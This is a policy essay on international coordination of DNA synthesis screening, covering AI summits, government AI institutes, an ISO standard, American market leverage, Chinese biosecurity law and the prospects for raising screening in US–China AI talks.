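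Governments never set the thresholds. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign and which did not substantively address biological weapons. The New Delhi summit a year later focused on economic development and wider access to AI. It attracted much broader support than the Paris summit but does not appear to have produced any commitment on biological risk.

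Part of the explanation is that the summits grew to include countries with few AI researchers and no frontier developer, which have more reason to ask for access to models than for thresholds on bioweapons. The Trump administration also dislikes international rules on AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the president rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology, though he conceded that it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

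The AI summits created two lasting institutions, one of which is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned this scientific review at the Bletchley summit, and it covers biological misuse. It gives countries without their own testers a shared account of the evidence but does not recommend policies.

A network of government AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network has run several joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. The published exercises covered general knowledge, performance in different languages, leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber skills.

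None of the published exercises tested biology. The American and British institutes tested two models for biological capability together in 2024, but that involved only two close allies. Testing biology is harder in a larger group because the test questions are sensitive, and each additional government makes a leak more likely. Some members may also have nobody qualified to mark the answers.

The network could still agree on methods without sharing the questions. If each institute used its own private questions but reported expert baselines and error rates in the same way, Japanese and British results, for example, would be easier to compare. This would help governments judge models, but it would not directly address refused DNA orders.

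### An ISO standard and free software

Companies can adopt a common standard without waiting for a treaty. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. It is mainly a quality standard, covering how manufacturers should make DNA and check that the sequence is correct. But according to Mehta and Hopkins, it also contains the international standard for synthesis screening.

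A company that sells in 20 countries would rather have one recognised certificate than 20 separate inspections. ISO also includes countries that would not sign an American screening agreement. Mehta and Hopkins add that NIST runs the American group that contributes to ISO's biotechnology standards, so it could bring its screening tests into the next version of the standard. They suggest that trade agreements could then commit governments to accept one another's certificates.

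The ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. According to its title, it covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes, so it leaves out the shorter pieces that make up a growing share of orders. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, whereas the November policy sets a four-year review. An ISO certificate won't be enough to put a foreign supplier on the American list, because the supplier will also need a screener that NIST has verified.

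Small providers are more likely to need help with screening than a certificate. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva that grew out of work at NTI, offers its screening software, the Common Mechanism, free to companies anywhere. It also works on making screening more uniform between countries. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, something most governments have not achieved. But IBBIS has no authority over anyone, and companies can ignore it without penalty.

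A Hindustan Times commentary points out that even when screening software is free, someone has to connect it to the ordering system, assess the flags and keep records that an auditor can read. It proposes that India build a shared service for this, much as it did for digital identity and payments, and offer it to laboratories at home and in other developing countries. Under the proposal, buyers could check instantly whether a supplier's accreditation was still valid, and one agency would help suppliers while another graded them.

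India would first have to clarify its own rules. It has regulated genetic engineering and dangerous organisms since 1989, but the commentary expresses doubt that its requirements for DNA orders are specific enough to audit. The commentary recommends starting with publicly funded laboratories, as the United States did. The idea is attractive because it would offer small companies some practical help along with a new obligation, but no government has yet agreed to pay for it.

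### How far American buyers can set the rules

Mehta and Hopkins trust commercial incentives more than diplomacy. They expect foreign companies to adopt American rules to keep their American customers, who buy around 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They suggest that American regulation could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

The 30–40% estimate is fairly uncertain. It comes from a report by the market research firm Mordor Intelligence on oligonucleotides (short pieces of DNA or RNA). Mehta and Hopkins give North America as a whole 40–55%. Canada and Mexico are very unlikely to buy 10–15% of the world's synthetic DNA together, so much of the difference probably comes from counting different products.

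The November policy also covers only part of that market. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate by Rocco Casagrande that 75% of American life sciences research has federal funding. If purchases followed the same pattern, the policy would cover 75% of 30–40%, or about 23–30% of world purchases. The true share is probably lower, since drug companies are among the biggest buyers and mostly spend their own money. The policy would cover close to half of all orders only if foreign suppliers applied the American rules to non-American customers.

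Some DNA providers that must screen orders from one country will screen all their orders, since running separate systems for different customers is inconvenient and they may want to advertise that they screen everything. Legal scholars call a similar pattern the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world adopt European rules to keep their European customers. Anu Bradford, who coined the term in 2012, argued that it depends partly on how hard it is for a company to make one version of its product for the strict market and another for everyone else. Doing so may be expensive for a carmaker, but a DNA provider can decide which orders to screen by looking at the delivery address.

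| Where a foreign provider sells | Under the November policy | If the Cotton-Klobuchar bill became law |
|---|---|---|
| To federally funded Americans | Must qualify for the list, but can treat other orders differently | Must screen orders from all American customers |
| Only to privately funded Americans | No duty | Must screen orders from all American customers |
| Only outside the United States | No duty | No duty |

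The argument fails in the last row, because a provider with no American customers loses nothing by ignoring American rules and may gain customers whom other companies have turned away. According to ChinaTalk, firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. If so, American purchasing power abroad, like the 2024 framework at home, has the least influence on the small companies that are least likely to screen.

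American policy can also weaken its own incentive for companies to screen DNA orders. In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act restricts federal spending on equipment and services from biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern, and its supporters mainly had Chinese companies in mind. A company that can't sell to federally funded laboratories, however well it screens, has no commercial reason to meet the American screening standard.

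Making market access conditional on screening has been the most effective international measure so far, because a government can impose it without other governments' consent and providers that don't comply lose access to the market. It should raise standards among exporters, but it can't set a minimum standard for all providers, and it doesn't give a provider in one country a way to learn that a provider in another has refused an order.

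### China's providers and China's rules

China is the most important of the countries that American rules only partly cover. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%, close to IFP's figure of 33% of gene-length providers, or about 66 companies. The two figures may not be independent, since ChinaTalk draws on IFP's work elsewhere in the article. Both are shares of companies, so China's share of the DNA sold could be much higher or lower.

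Several of the biggest providers in China have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). GenScript, which has large operations in China, was a founding member in 2009, and BGI joined in 2017. Mehta and Hopkins also list Tsingke Biotech as a member. These firms have promised to screen, but they are only a few of China's several dozen providers, and nobody outside the consortium checks whether they keep that promise.

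Mehta and Hopkins describe China as the largest market without national guidance on synthesis screening. ChinaTalk makes the narrower claim that China has no mandatory national screening regime. Both descriptions seem to be right, though Chinese law does address the subject.

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021. Article 39 sets up a control list of important equipment and "special biological agents". Anyone who buys or imports a listed item must register it so that the authorities can trace it, and private individuals may not buy or own listed items. This ban is stricter than anything in the American policy. China also requires licences to export certain pathogens and genetic material linked to their ability to cause disease, so a Chinese provider can't lawfully ship some sequences abroad without one.

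But these rules control listed items. They don't require providers to run screening software on each order, define what counts as a match, or explain how to decide whether a customer's purpose is legitimate. A careful company could infer that it has to screen orders to comply, as a European company would under the proposed Biotech Act, but a company that didn't screen could say it never knew what the sequence was. According to ChinaTalk, parts of the Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement, so Beijing might be able to introduce one through regulations without a new law.

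ChinaTalk also argues that China would find customer screening easier than most countries would, because the state already verifies the identity of most of its population. That would help with checking identity, but not with the harder job of judging whether a use is legitimate. A Chinese identity system also provides little information about buyers in other countries.

### Biology and the US–China AI dialogue

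President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official wording quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) is very general. China's version refers to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", which could include biological weapons, but neither government's version mentions them. The arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification.

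Journalists and outside experts raised biological risks more readily than the governments did. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. On the day of the September summit, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* called it imperative that the two presidents start work on AI and bioweapons. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists for seven years, describes biological risk as a concern both sides share.

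Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drug controls. Neither report mentions biology, and there is no public record of the two governments discussing it in their dialogue.

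Biological risk could come up in discussions of model testing. Bessent had said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Officials could compare how they test for biological capability without discussing DNA. This might be worth doing because Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions much more readily than American ones in CAISI's test. But the exchange would have to be limited to methods, since a more detailed one would show each side what the other considers dangerous.

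ChinaTalk argues for putting DNA screening on the agenda. It distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, which works only if both sides act together, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does something it already wants to do and shows the other that it has done it. A limit on missiles is contingent, because a country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Screening can be demonstrated cooperation, because requiring it would make China safer even if the United States didn't do the same. Chinese drug companies would lose very little time, since ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years.

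China and the United States both have reason to want DNA synthesis screening. China went through Covid and does not want another pandemic. The costs of screening fall on DNA providers, so neither government would have to slow down its AI companies.

Screening is only partly verifiable, although ChinaTalk calls it "relatively verifiable". Outsiders can see whether a government has published a screening rule, but they can't easily see whether a provider in Shenzhen reviews its flagged orders properly. Beijing would be unlikely to welcome American inspectors or test purchases. Screening by commercial companies also wouldn't reveal anything about a state weapons programme.

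Distrust is the main argument against raising the subject. American intelligence agencies have included China in their annual assessments of biological weapons threats since 2022, and the two governments still dispute the origin of Covid. A request to discuss dangerous DNA could easily turn into an exchange of accusations. According to Mehta and Hopkins, Chinese nationals ran an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas, and the case led to calls for tougher measures aimed specifically at Chinese providers.

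The dialogue may also be too fragile to take on another subject. In *VOA's US, China plan AI incident channel*, former White House official Chris McGuire says the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that for the incident channel alone, each country first needs a domestic system for companies to report serious incidents, and then both must agree on which ones to pass on. Officials may not want to discuss how to identify suspicious DNA orders while they are still defining an AI incident.

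These arguments are stronger against an ambitious agreement than against bringing up screening at all. Sharing customers' names or lists of dangerous sequences would require more trust than exists, but a statement that each country intends to make its providers screen would require very little. Such a statement would resemble the 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which also had no inspectors but which officials could build on two years later.

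Trump and Xi should have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But the American negotiating position has a weakness until Congress passes a law that covers privately funded orders, because Washington would be asking Beijing to impose a rule on all Chinese providers that the United States hasn't imposed on all American ones.
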